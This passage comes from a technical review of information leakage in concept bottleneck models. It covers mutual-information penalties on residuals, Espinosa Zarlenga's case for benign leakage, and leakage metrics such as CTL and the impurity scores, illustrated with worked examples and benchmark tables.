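| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The average of R is zero whether C is 0 or 1, so R has no correlation with C. But the size of R reveals C and its sign reveals U. Even a single-layer classifier can predict all four labels from R without using the concept score.

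### Penalising mutual information

Mutual information captures dependence that correlation can miss, because it is zero only when two variables are independent. The residual in the table has no correlation with C, yet I(C;R) is 1 bit. Minimizing mutual information during training is difficult because it must be estimated from examples. Many neural estimators give lower bounds, and minimizing a lower bound does not guarantee that the true value falls.

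Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, proposed an upper bound that compares matched pairs with shuffled ones. In a matched pair, the concepts c and the residual r come from the same image, and in a shuffled pair they come from different images. The bound is

I(C;R) ≤ E_matched[log p(r|c)] − E_shuffled[log p(r|c)].

If the residual is independent of the concepts, p(r|c) is the same for matched and shuffled pairs, so the difference is zero. If the residual copies the concepts, the difference is large because matched pairs are likely and shuffled pairs are very unlikely.

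The proof takes two steps. By definition, I(C;R) = E_matched[log p(r|c)] − E[log p(r)], so the gap between the bound and the true value is

E[log p(r)] − E_shuffled[log p(r|c)].

The gap can't be negative, because p(r) is the average of p(r|c) over all concept values, and the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The gap is zero only when C and R are independent.

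The bound can be very loose. If R copies the bit C with a 5% error rate, I(C;R) is 0.71 bits but the bound is 1.91 bits, more than the single bit that C contains. The looseness matters less when the bound is used as a penalty than when it is used as a measurement, because the bound still reaches zero when C and R are independent.

Nobody knows p(r|c) for a real network, so a second network q(r|c) has to estimate it. Training then alternates between two updates.

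1. For a batch of images, the model computes the concept and residual outputs. An update to q makes it better at predicting each image's residual from its concepts.
2. With q fixed, the training procedure computes the difference between matched and shuffled pairs. An update to the residual then lowers this difference along with the task loss.

The second update changes the residual's distribution, so q has to be trained again. This resembles the adversary that Koh and colleagues suggested in 2020, since q is repeatedly trained to detect traces of the concepts in the residual while the residual is trained to remove them. Comparing every residual in a batch of N with every set of concepts takes N² evaluations of q, but Cheng and colleagues show that comparing each image's residual with one randomly chosen mismatched set gives the same estimate on average.

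When q replaces p, the result is an upper bound only if q approximates p well enough. Cheng and colleagues used a Gaussian for q, with a mean and spread that depend on its input. For the residual in the table, the best such q would give an estimate of about 0.4 bits when the true value is 1 bit. Cheng and colleagues prove that if q is close to p, the estimate is either a valid upper bound or close to the true value, but it is hard to check how close q is to p in a trained model.

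Cheng and colleagues used the penalty in a closely related way, to keep two representations in an image classifier independent, one for the image's content and the other for the data set it came from. A classifier trained this way on ordinary handwritten digits recognised 94.6% of digits on coloured backgrounds. Accuracy was 76.4% when they used a bound like that of Alemi and colleagues, and 59.9% for a classifier trained only on the ordinary digits.

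Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) brought the penalty to concept models in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their concepts were an agent's beliefs in a simple game, such as which of two landmarks was the target, and the residual held whatever else the agent needed to choose a move. They wanted the residual to be independent of the concepts so that the agent couldn't bypass its stated beliefs. Their experiments tested a reward for predicting other agents' beliefs, not the penalty itself, and they left a closer study of the residual for later. Zabounidis and colleagues, including many of the same researchers, carried out that study.

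### True concepts, random concepts and random residuals

Zabounidis and colleagues doubted that a mutual-information estimate was enough to determine whether a model depended on its concepts, so they changed the inputs to the label predictor in three ways.

- They replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. If the predictor uses the concepts, accuracy should rise.
- They replaced the predicted concepts with those of another, randomly chosen image. Accuracy should fall sharply, and if it doesn't, the residual must be supplying the same information.
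- They replaced the residual with arbitrary residual values. With a complete concept set, accuracy should hardly change. With an incomplete one, it should fall to what the concepts support.

They used four sets of concepts. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 groups of five, and they used the groups as the concepts. Knowing the group leaves five equally likely classes, so perfect concepts alone give 20% accuracy. CUB provided two sets, the majority-voted labels and the noisy per-image labels, and they trained separate models on each. The fourth set came from the knee x-rays. All figures are percentages of correct labels, averaged over three training runs.

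| Data set | Model | Predicted concepts | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | No residual | 11 | 20 | 1 | – |
| | Plain residual | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| | Cross-correlation penalty | 60 | 73 | 59 | 2 |
| | Whitening | 60 | 68 | 59 | 2 |
| | Mutual-information penalty | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |
| CUB, noisy labels | No residual | 47 | 37 | 2 | – |
| | Plain residual | 76 | 77 | 74 | 2 |
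| | Cross-correlation penalty | 76 | 77 | 72 | 2 |
| | Whitening | 77 | 79 | 74 | 2 |
| | Mutual-information penalty | 73 | 75 | 54 | 5 |
| CUB, voted labels | No residual | 75 | 99 | 2 | – |
| | Plain residual | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| | Cross-correlation penalty | 79 | 94 | 61 | 16 |
| | Whitening | 79 | 96 | 60 | 22 |
| | Mutual-information penalty | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |
| Knee x-rays | No residual | 69 | 96 | 39 | – |
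| | Plain residual | 72 | 78 | 67 | 46 |
| | Cross-correlation penalty | 72 | 82 | 56 | 57 |
| | Whitening | 71 | 90 | 38 | 56 |
| | Mutual-information penalty | 67 | 94 | 40 | 66 |

The clearest result is on CIFAR-100. With a plain residual, giving the model another image's concepts lowered accuracy only from 60% to 59%, so the concepts had almost no effect on its predictions. With the mutual-information penalty, the same swap lowered accuracy to 8%. Even a model that relied entirely on the concepts to identify the group could score up to about 5%, because a random image belongs to the right group one time in twenty. When Zabounidis and colleagues randomised the residual instead, the penalised model scored 11%, the same as a model with no residual. The penalty did not reduce accuracy here, and the penalised model gained the most from being given the true concepts.

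The plain residual also shows that correcting concepts is not enough to test whether a model relies on them. True concepts raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 60% to 72%, but wrong concepts barely lowered it. The label predictor seems to have used the concepts when the residual did not clearly favor one label, and followed the residual when the two clearly disagreed.

On CUB with voted labels, random concepts left the plain residual model at 75% accuracy and reduced the penalised model to 19%. Whitening matched the penalty at 96% when the concepts were true, but still scored 60% when they were random. The penalty did not fully separate the residual from the concepts, however. The voted concepts nearly determine the species, so a properly separated residual should hardly matter, but randomising the residual lowered accuracy from 76% to 44%.

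The benefit of true concepts also depended on the size of the residual. On CIFAR-100, it peaked at about two residual units for the plain and cross-correlation models and then declined. With the mutual-information penalty, it kept growing as Zabounidis and colleagues added units, presumably because the penalty kept the extra units from duplicating the concepts.

### What separation cost

On the knee x-rays, the mutual-information penalty reduced accuracy from 72% to 67%, two points below a model with no residual. The ten concepts are nearly complete for this task, since predicting from the true concepts gave 96% accuracy. The unpenalised residual therefore had little missing information to add, and its three-point advantage over no residual probably came from compensating for concepts that the encoder had misjudged. A residual independent of the concepts can't do that. It is less clear why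 the penalised model did worse than one with no residual, and with three training runs the two-point difference may be partly chance. Randomising the penalised residual lowered accuracy by only one point, so the model had in effect become an ordinary concept bottleneck.

On CUB with noisy labels, the penalty reduced accuracy from 76% to 73%. With random concepts, accuracy fell to 54%, compared with 74% for the plain residual. Zabounidis and colleagues think separation only does harm here, because it makes the label predictor depend on unreliable concepts. They call these concepts too noisy to be useful, which seems too strong, because a model with no residual reached 47% from its concept scores, where chance is 0.5%. Using the true annotations instead lowered this to 37%, almost exactly what Saralajew and colleagues got from the same annotations. The encoder's estimates were evidently more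 useful than one crowdworker's answers, either because they averaged out the mistakes or because they leaked extra information.

Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that mutual information is a better predictor than cross-correlation of how well a model responds to true concepts, except with small residuals. Their results support this on CIFAR-100 from four residual units upwards, where mutual information explains 56% to 88% of the variation and cross-correlation at most 13%. The results on the knee data mostly support it too, but on voted CUB, cross-correlation was the better predictor at five of the seven residual sizes. The mutual-information estimates come from the same CLUB method used to train one of the models, so they aren't an independent check.

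### Is independence the right demand?

Debot and Marra argue that making the residual independent of the concepts is neither sufficient nor necessary for a prediction that people can interpret. A residual R = U is independent of the concepts C but still opaque, so independence isn't sufficient. Nor is it necessary, because the label predictor may ignore the residual, and then the residual's contents don't affect the prediction.

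Requiring the residual to be independent of the concepts can also stop it from doing something useful. One of the models studied keeps a list of simple logical rules, and its residual only selects which rule to apply to the concepts. If the concepts are complete, they contain everything relevant to that choice, so a residual independent of them could only choose at random. Similarly, a linear label predictor can't express a label that is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is true. A residual can supply the missing combination of concepts, but independence would forbid it.

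The more common difficulty is that missing concepts tend to be correlated with named ones. If "lives on water" is a named concept and "webbed feet" is not, a residual that encodes webbed feet also carries a good deal of information about living on water. If we change the two-bit example so that U matches C 90% of the time, knowing C leaves only 0.47 bits of uncertainty about U. The natural residual, R = U, then shares 0.53 bits with C, and an independence penalty would push the model away from it even though it contains only the missing concept.

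The penalty need not reduce accuracy here, because another residual, R = C XOR U, satisfies it. R is 0 when the two bits match and 1 when they differ.

| C | U | R = C XOR U | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

R is 1 in 10% of cases whatever the value of C, so I(C;R) = 0. R is also independent of U. Yet C and R together determine U, so a label predictor given both is always right. The residual is perfectly independent of the concept, but it only indicates whether a bird is an exception to the usual pattern, and doesn't correspond to webbed feet or any other visible feature. Someone who tried to interpret R by looking at the birds for which it is 1 would find that it is no more common among birds with webbed feet than among the rest.

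This solution requires the match to be equally likely for both values of C. If U were 1 for 10% of cases with C = 0 and 60% of cases with C = 1, a residual computed from C and U alone could be independent of C only if it were constant. The residual would then have to leave out the missing information, include unrelated detail from the image to hide its dependence on C, or share some information with C.

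Zabounidis and colleagues' tests also can't distinguish R = U from R = C XOR U. In the original example, C and U are separate fair coin flips, so both residuals are independent of C. Under either definition of R, a model given random concepts or a random residual is right half the time. Zabounidis and colleagues anticipated that a residual might be meaningful only given the concepts, and expected that in that case random concepts would reduce accuracy nearly to chance. But low accuracy in that test shows that the model needs the concepts, not that a person could understand the residual.

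The difference matters when someone corrects a concept. Suppose C and U are both 0 but the encoder predicts C = 1. If R = U, the model predicts 2, and correcting C gives the right label, 0. If R = C XOR U and the residual layer uses the same wrong value of C, then R is 1 instead of 0. The model still predicts 2, but correcting C while R stays at 1 changes the implied value of U from 0 to 1, so the model predicts 1. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* proves that the harm from correcting a concept while the residual stays fixed can be arbitrarily large.

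### Letting the residual follow the concepts

Marcou and colleagues drop the demand for independence. They want a residual that is neither independent of the concepts nor a copy of them, so that a correction to a concept can update the residual too. For each image, their model predicts a joint Gaussian distribution over the concept logits and the residual logits, including how they vary together. When someone corrects the concepts, the average of the residual moves from μ_R to

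μ_R + Σ_RC Σ_CC⁻¹ (corrected logits − predicted logits),

where Σ_CC describes how the concepts vary together and Σ_RC how the residual varies with them. With one concept and one residual unit, each with a variance of 1, and a covariance of 0.5, moving the concept's logit from 1 to −3 moves the residual's average down by 2. With a covariance of zero the residual wouldn't move, which is the situation an independence penalty aims for.

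With 22 concepts on CUB, this model was 68.2% accurate, compared with 64.8% for a concept embedding model and 49.0% for a similar model with no residual. With nine concepts on the animal data set AwA2, the figures were 91.8%, 91.9% and 68.4%. Concept accuracy was about the same for all three. Marcou and colleagues did not compare their model with one that has a residual and a mutual-information penalty, so the results don't show which approach works better. They also acknowledge that correcting a concept barely changes the residual when the predicted covariance for an image is small, which can happen for every image even if the residual and the concepts are closely related across the data set.

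### Limiting how much gets through

A model can also restrict the amount of extra information rather than its relation to the concepts. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Benign Leakage in Static Concept Embedding Models* (2026) starts from concept embedding models, which use image-dependent vectors. The Static Concept Embedding Model replaces these with vectors that are the same for every image, so they can't carry details of a particular one. It learns them by vector quantisation, which swaps each continuous vector for an entry in a short learned list.

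With fixed vectors alone, the model would be only as accurate as its concepts allow. It therefore adds a limited amount of information from the image, projected onto the fixed vectors with a dot product. A dot product reduces two vectors to one number, which can carry much less information than a whole vector computed from the image. A dual information bottleneck controls the trade-off between the concepts and the added information. The paper calls this added information "benign leakage" and reports accuracy that matches or exceeds that of the leading alternatives.

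Limiting how much information the residual holds discourages it from copying the concepts, even without explicitly requiring independence. Suppose training rewards information about the label and applies a penalty of β for each bit that the residual holds about the image. In the original two-bit example, where the label predictor already has C, the penalty is β for R = U and 2β for a copy of both bits. Both give the same accuracy, so copying C only adds to the penalty. But this limit doesn't make the residual any easier to interpret. When U matches C 90% of the time, R = U holds a full bit and R = C XOR U holds only 0.47 bits, so the penalty favors C XOR U, which corresponds to no visible feature.

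## The case that some leakage is harmless

A residual is one place to keep information that the concepts lack. In an ICML 2026 position paper, Espinosa Zarlenga counts all such information as leakage, whether it reaches the label predictor through a residual, a concept vector or a concept score. On this view, researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

The argument starts from the claim that concept sets are normally incomplete, so a label predictor that receives only the concepts loses accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that people won't give up much accuracy for interpretability, and cites user studies in which participants put accuracy first. If that is right, a useful model has to let some information beyond the concepts reach the label predictor. The designer then has to decide where the model keeps that information and make sure that correcting a concept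 still works.

Espinosa Zarlenga does not deny that leakage can do harm, and compares the proposal with research on large language models. Those researchers use sparse autoencoders to find internal features that each respond to a single concept, then steer the model by changing one of those features. They don't expect the rest of the network to be free of other information.

### Two conditions

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Divide the bottleneck into the concept scores Ĉ, which an intervention changes, and everything else, R, which it leaves alone. Sufficiency requires R to hold all the information about the label that the true concepts lack:

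I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C).

Localisation requires each score to add as much information about the label as its true concept would, even for someone who already has the rest of the bottleneck:

I(Y;Ĉᵢ|R,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ).

The subscript −i means every concept except the i-th. If R or another score also contains information about concept i, score i adds less, so the left side falls. Localisation therefore also tends to rule out interconcept leakage, which Parisini and colleagues define as two predicted scores sharing more information than the two true concepts do.

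In the two-bit example, where C and U are fair coin flips and Y = 2C + U, the right side of each condition is 1 bit. The table gives the left sides for five possible bottlenecks.

| Score Ĉ | R | Sufficiency | Localisation | Benign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | nothing | 0 bits | 1 bit | no |
| four values, one per label | nothing | 0 bits | 2 bits | no |
| C | U | 1 bit | 1 bit | yes |
| C | C and U | 1 bit | 0 bits | no |
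| C | C XOR U | 1 bit | 1 bit | yes |

The four-valued score fails because an intervention overwrites the whole number and erases U along with the mistake. A concept embedding model can keep U if its vectors are (1, U) for "present" and (0, U) for "absent", since switching between them changes only the first entry. If both vectors are (C, U), switching changes nothing and the model fails localisation.

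R = C XOR U meets the conditions, although it corresponds to nothing a person could see in the image. A better residual can fail them. Suppose U matches C 90% of the time. R = U is still sufficient, because it holds all 0.47 bits about the label that C doesn't provide. But knowing U now makes C easy to guess, so the score adds only 0.47 bits about the label, while the true concept carries 1 bit. R = U therefore fails localisation, while R = C XOR U passes. A penalty that requires the residual to be independent of the concepts gives the same result.

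Espinosa Zarlenga describes benign leakage as necessary for a model that is both accurate and responsive to corrections. The correlated example seems to be an exception. There, a label predictor that computes 2Ĉ + R with R = U is right whenever Ĉ is right, and correcting a wrong Ĉ always fixes the label. The model nevertheless fails localisation by half a bit.

The conditions are also not enough to make corrections work. They describe the information in the bottleneck, not how the label predictor uses it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a hybrid model could meet both conditions and still ignore corrections. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* proves that corrections can even do harm in such a model.

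### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a full-intervention loss, which is the task loss when the label predictor receives the true value of every concept. For a hybrid model, the total loss for one example is

L_Y(f(ĉ, r), y) + λ L_C(ĉ, c) + λ_int L_Y(f(c, r), y).

Computing the last term requires running the label predictor once more, which added about 10% to the training time of a concept embedding model. In a model without a residual, this term becomes L_Y(f(c), y), the loss that independent training uses for the label predictor. RandInt approximates the term by correcting randomly chosen concepts during training.

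The link to sufficiency takes a few steps. Assume that correcting every concept leaves a bottleneck made up of C and R, and that the label predictor is flexible enough to give the true probability of each label. Its lowest possible cross-entropy is then the uncertainty that remains about the label:

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

Training can't change H(Y|C), which depends only on the data, so minimising the loss means maximising I(Y;R|C). Because R is computed from the image X, I(Y;R|C) can't exceed I(Y;X|C), and R is sufficient when the two are equal.

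The same calculation shows why the loss doesn't guarantee localisation. In the two-bit example, the lowest possible loss is 1 bit with no residual and zero with R = U, but it is also zero when R copies both bits.

Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that training would avoid the copy because of simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to favour simple solutions. When the label predictor receives the true C, it can read C from the score and needs only U from the residual. If it ignored the score, the encoder would have to compute C a second time and store it in the residual alongside U. The first arrangement seems simpler, so training should produce it, and the label predictor should learn to respond to corrections.

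In a real network, the first arrangement may not be simpler, because a residual that copies the concepts could be easier to learn. The plain-residual models of Zabounidis and colleagues provide a test, because their semi-independent training fits the residual and the label predictor with exactly this loss. On CIFAR-100, supplying the true concepts improved these models' predictions, but supplying another image's concepts barely worsened them, so simplicity bias did not produce localisation there.

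### Twenty-two concepts and 500 residual units

The main experiments used a linear label predictor and 22 of CUB's voted concepts, which came from 7 of the 28 groups of related attributes. The baseline was an independently trained model with soft scores. Espinosa Zarlenga treats it as almost free of leakage because its label predictor learned from true concepts.

Some leaky models trained without the new loss responded to corrections about as well as this baseline or better. They included concept embedding models with RandInt and hybrids with a small residual. Joint models that pass on logits, concept embedding models without RandInt, and hybrids with 500 residual units hardly improved or got worse. With all 112 concepts, even these models improved when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected them, though less than the baseline did.

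These results show that leakage can undermine interventions, as critics say, but doesn't have to. Adding the full-intervention loss also made the unresponsive models responsive. The hardest case was the hybrid, which has 500 residual units and only 22 concept scores. It used λ_int = 5, the weight that gave the best accuracy over a series of corrections on validation data.

| Measure | Hybrid with the loss | Non-leaky baseline |
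|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy before corrections | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Average concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The hybrid was 26 points more accurate than the baseline and predicted the concepts almost equally well. After enough corrections, it also exceeded the accuracy that the baseline reached with all 22 concepts correct, so it must still have been using information from outside the concepts.

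But information that the concepts lack may explain only part of the 26-point gain. Marcou and colleagues, who selected 22 concepts by the same procedure, found that a linear classifier given the concepts' true values was 84.9% accurate. Their hard model, which had to estimate the concepts, was 47.9% accurate, so most of its errors came from misjudged concepts rather than missing ones.

The amount of missing information is also small. Every photograph of a species has the same voted labels, so an accuracy of 85% means that the 22 labels sort the 200 species into at least about 170 groups. Less than 1 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify the species is therefore missing. Much of the hybrid's advantage probably comes from a residual that corrects for concept errors, which it can only do with information about the named concepts. Sufficiency doesn't require that information, and localisation is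 meant to keep it out of the residual.

Measuring accuracy after setting every concept to its true value is a cleaner test, because no concept errors remain. Marcou and colleagues trained their own residual model with a version of the same loss, and it exceeded 90% on this test. The gain over 84.9% must come from information outside the 22 concepts, and it is much smaller than 26 points.

Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the experiments on four other tasks: CUB with all 312 of its noisier attributes, the animal data set AwA2 with 9 concepts, the small-image set CIFAR-10 with 143 automatically generated concepts, and SUN with 717 kinds of scene. The loss also made hybrids and concept embedding models highly responsive to corrections on these tasks.

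Soft joint models trained with the loss, by contrast, started out more accurate than the baseline on AwA2 but lost accuracy at first when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected their concept scores. Those scores hold the models' extra information, and each correction overwrites some of it.

SUN has only about 20 images per class, so a residual can easily memorise them. If it does, the label predictor can get every training label right without using the concepts, and the full-intervention loss will still be low. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore also tested models trained with each residual unit switched off 75% of the time. This suggests that the loss may not be enough on its own when the residual can memorise the training set.

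### A network with no concept loss

Espinosa Zarlenga also applied the loss to an ordinary opaque network, assigning each of the 22 concepts to a neuron in the next-to-last layer. No loss compared these neurons with the concept labels, and the other neurons in the layer could carry any information. But the extra run of the label predictor replaced the 22 neurons' outputs with the true concept values.

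The trained network became more accurate when Espinosa Zarlenga set those neurons to the correct values. The neurons had also come to track their concepts without help, with an average AUC of 80.79%. This is probably because the label predictor learns from the extra run what a 1 on the "black wings" neuron implies about the species. The ordinary task loss then rewards the encoder for producing a high value on that neuron when the species has black wings.

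*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar result for MixCEM, a model that represents each concept with a pair of fixed vectors and adds a residual computed from the image. One term in its loss measures task error when the label predictor receives only the fixed vectors that match the true concepts. With this term, the model stayed highly responsive to corrections even when the concept loss had zero weight.

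Both results suggest that training with interventions can lead a network to encode concept information in the intended neurons. Both networks still needed concept annotations, however, because the interventions supplied the true labels during training. The opaque network's AUC of 80.79% is also well below the hybrid's 93.65%, so reading concepts from its neurons would be much less reliable.

### What the largest weights show

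Critics also say that leakage makes a model less interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this claim can't be tested until the critics say how to measure interpretability, and that the hybrid does at least as well as the baseline on the usual measures. Another point of comparison is whether the two models use the concepts in the same way.

Both label predictors are linear, so each species has one weight for every input. Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five largest weights for each species in the hybrid, which has 522 inputs, and in the baseline, which has 22. On average, the two lists had 4.31 inputs in common. Two baselines trained from different random starting points had 4.45 in common, and the difference is not statistically significant. A hybrid trained without the full-intervention loss had only 2.01 in common with the baseline. Lists of other lengths gave similar results.

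The loss clearly changed the label predictor. When trained with this loss, the hybrid gives its largest weights to concepts, mostly the same ones as a model that has only concepts to use.

This doesn't show that the residual matters little, because an input's influence depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight, and many small influences can add up. Suppose a species has five concepts with weights of 2, each present in half of all images, and 500 residual units with weights of 0.1 and standard deviations of 1. If all of them vary independently, the standard deviation of the concepts' combined contribution to the species' score is

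2 × 0.5 × √5 ≈ 2.24,

and that of the residual's contribution is

0.1 × √500 ≈ 2.24.

The five largest weights all belong to concepts, yet the residual has just as much influence, and more if its units tend to rise and fall together. The weights also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, since doubling a unit's output and halving its weight doesn't change any prediction.

The hybrid was far more accurate than the baseline, although its concept scores were no better, so the residual probably decided many of its predictions. Giving the model another image's residual, as Zabounidis and colleagues did, would test this directly.

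### Partial explanations

A more specific objection is that someone reading a leaky model's concept scores can't fully reconstruct its reasoning. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept set is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions.

This reply seems to rest on a confusion between the correct label and the model's prediction. In a strict model, the concepts account for the prediction even when they are too incomplete to account for the correct label. In the two-bit example, a strict model might predict 2 whenever C = 1. It is wrong half the time, but a reader who knows the rule can always see how it got its answer. A leaky model correctly predicts 2 for one image and 3 for another with the same concept, but the reader can't tell from the concept why the predictions differ.

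Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a partial explanation is still useful, since experts often explain their own decisions only partially. He sees no good reason to choose a much less accurate model that explains no more. This argument is persuasive when accuracy matters most, but less so for someone who has to check or justify individual decisions, because a strict model lets them trace each prediction back to the concepts.

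### When the images change

The remaining objections concern safety. Espinosa Zarlenga treats shortcut learning as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to show that leaky concept models are safe from it.

Another safety problem depends more directly on the bottleneck's design. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested how well correcting a model's concepts works on degraded images. They added specks of noise to the CUB photographs, affecting at most 10% of each image, and then set all 112 concepts to their true values. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model without a residual reached about 84% accuracy on both clean and noisy photographs. With a residual, it reached 88% on the clean ones but only 50% on the noisy ones.

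In leakage poisoning, correcting the concepts gives the label predictor the same concept scores for a noisy photograph as for a clean one, but the residual still reflects the noise. The models without a residual recovered fully, so this is not a weakness of all neural networks. Mutual information depends on the distribution of the data, so a residual can meet the sufficiency and localisation conditions on clean photographs and still mislead the label predictor on noisy ones.

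MixCEM reduces the problem by shrinking a concept's residual when the concept prediction is uncertain. It multiplies the residual by 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy in bits of the predicted probability p. A prediction of 0.5 removes the residual, 0.9 keeps about half of it, and 0.99 keeps 92%. This helps because concept predictions tend to be less certain on unfamiliar images.

On an incomplete version of CUB with 5% of pixels corrupted, MixCEM was 29.7% accurate before any corrections, compared with 24.1% for a concept embedding model. It also gained more from corrections on noisy images, though it did not always regain the accuracy it had on clean ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note that if the noise also hides a concept from the expert, the expert cannot correct it, and some of the misleading residual may still get through.

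## Whether leakage can be measured

Each of these positions relies on measurements of leakage. Almudévar and colleagues judge their models by the Uncertainty Reduction Ratio, and Galliamov and colleagues use two impurity scores. Zabounidis and colleagues estimate mutual information and also replace concepts and residuals with random ones. These measures are based on different definitions of leakage, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

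Accuracy can't replace measures of leakage. In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) trained two models on the same three independent concepts. One model passed concept probabilities to its task predictor, and the other passed logits. The two had almost identical concept and task accuracy, but the correlations among concept scores were very different in each model.

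### Information about the label and other concepts

Parisini and colleagues turn each of their two kinds of leakage into a score. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Y)/H(Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)/H(Y)),

and a model's CTL is the average over its concepts. In the two-bit example, the four-valued score carries 2 bits about the label, the true concept carries 1 bit, and H(Y) is 2 bits. CTL is therefore 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5.

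The interconcept leakage score (ICL) applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)] / √(H(Ĉᵢ) H(Ĉⱼ))).

If U is a second annotated concept and the model predicts it exactly, the two scores have 1 bit of mutual information and the true concepts have none. The scores have entropies of 2 bits and 1 bit, so ICL is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

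Averaging CTL across a model's scores can hide a serious leak in one of them. Identifying one of CUB's 200 species takes about 7.6 bits, so a score that leaks one bit has a CTL of 0.13. If the other 111 scores leak nothing, the model's average CTL is about 0.001.

CTL also compares how much information there is, not what it is about. Suppose the encoder outputs U as its score for C. The score carries 1 bit about the label, just as the true concept does, so CTL is zero. Concept accuracy of 50% would reveal this mistake, but a milder one is harder to notice. A score that is wrong about C 11% of the time loses half a bit about C. If it also carries half a bit about U, CTL is again zero, and concept accuracy is still 89%.

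The opposite error occurs when the annotations are noisy. Suppose half of all bird species typically have black wings, and the labels for individual photographs disagree with the species' typical colour 18% of the time. Such a label carries only 0.32 bits about the species, while a score that always matches the typical colour carries 1 bit. CTL counts the difference as leakage, even if the score is only ever 0 or 1. That may be right if the encoder infers wing colour from the species, but not if it detects wing colour in the photograph more accurately than the annotators did.

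### Impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoid estimating mutual information. For every pair of concepts, they train a small network to predict true concept j from predicted score i, and put its AUC in row i and column j of a table. They call this table the purity matrix, π(Ĉ,C). A second table, π(C,C), shows how well the true concepts predict one another. The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) measures how far apart the tables are:

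OIS = (2/k) × √(sum of squared differences between the tables).

The score runs from 0 to 1. Comparing against the true concepts accounts for natural associations, such as the one between black wings and a black throat. AUC is easier to compute than mutual information, and it works even when a model represents each concept by a vector.

When C and U are both annotated, the four-valued score for C predicts U with an AUC of 1, while the true C predicts it with an AUC of 0.5. If everything else is exact, OIS is (2/2) × 0.5 = 0.5. OIS is also 0.5 if nothing leaks into the score for C but the score for U is constant, because the AUC for predicting U from its own score falls from 1 to 0.5. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues meant OIS to count missing information as well as excess information, so a high value may only mean that the model predicts its concepts badly. If C is the only annotated concept,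 OIS is zero however much information about U its score contains.

Their Niche Impurity Score (NIS) is meant to detect information spread over several scores. A concept's niche is the set of scores whose absolute correlation with the true concept exceeds a threshold. A network then predicts the concept from the scores outside the niche. NIS is the AUC of these predictions, averaged over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1, and a value of 0.5 is supposed to mean no impurity.

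This definition can give false alarms, because a concept's own score falls outside its niche when the threshold is high. For example, if a score has a correlation of 0.8 with its concept and predicts it with an AUC of 0.95, and no other score contains information about that concept, the AUC outside the niche is 0.5 for thresholds up to 0.8 and 0.95 above that. NIS is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.59. Concepts that naturally occur together also raise NIS, since it includes no comparison with the true concepts. Part of the fall in NIS that Galliamov and colleagues reported could therefore come from scores that track their own concepts more closely.

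*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) uses CTL to measure leakage and adds a separate purity score. For each true concept, the purity calculation finds the two predicted scores that agree with it best and takes the gap between their levels of agreement. Agreement is based on the variation of information, H(C|Ĉ) + H(Ĉ|C), which is zero only when each variable determines the other. A large gap means that one predicted score matches the concept much better than any other does. But if two true concepts nearly always occur together, the gap is small even for a perfect encoder.

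### Checks on the scores

A leakage score should be able to differ between models that have the same accuracy, and Parisini and colleagues found pairs of equally accurate models with different scores on their measure. A leakage score should also be close to zero for hard models, which have little room for extra information. OIS does poorly on this second test in Galliamov and colleagues' results for CUB, where a hard independent model scored about four-fifths as high as a soft joint model. Concept errors probably account for much of the hard model's score. With CTL, Alshami and colleagues found more leakage in soft models than in hard ones. They also found that leakage falls when designers aim for higher concept accuracy.

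Parisini and colleagues then tested whether leakage predicts how a model responds to interventions. On CUB, the correlation with intervention performance was 0.72 for their leakage measure and 0.44 for OIS. On HAM10K, a set of skin-lesion images, the correlations were 0.49 and −0.06, so OIS had almost no linear relationship with intervention performance there.

These results favour the newer scores, but a correlation of 0.72 explains about half of the variation between models, and 0.49 explains about a quarter. The relationship may also be partly indirect, because training with a low weight on the concept loss tends to increase leakage and can make concepts less accurate. A score that only tracked this weight might therefore also predict intervention performance.

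### Leakage spread over several scores

CTL uses one score at a time, and ICL uses two at a time but not the label. Neither measure can detect information about the label that appears only when several scores are combined.

Suppose a model has two named concepts, C₁ and C₂, and the label also depends on an unnamed bit U. Let V be an irrelevant detail, such as whether the photograph is bright. All four are independent fair coin flips. The encoder slightly raises the score for C₁ when V = 1 and the score for C₂ when V XOR U = 1.

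| U | V | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
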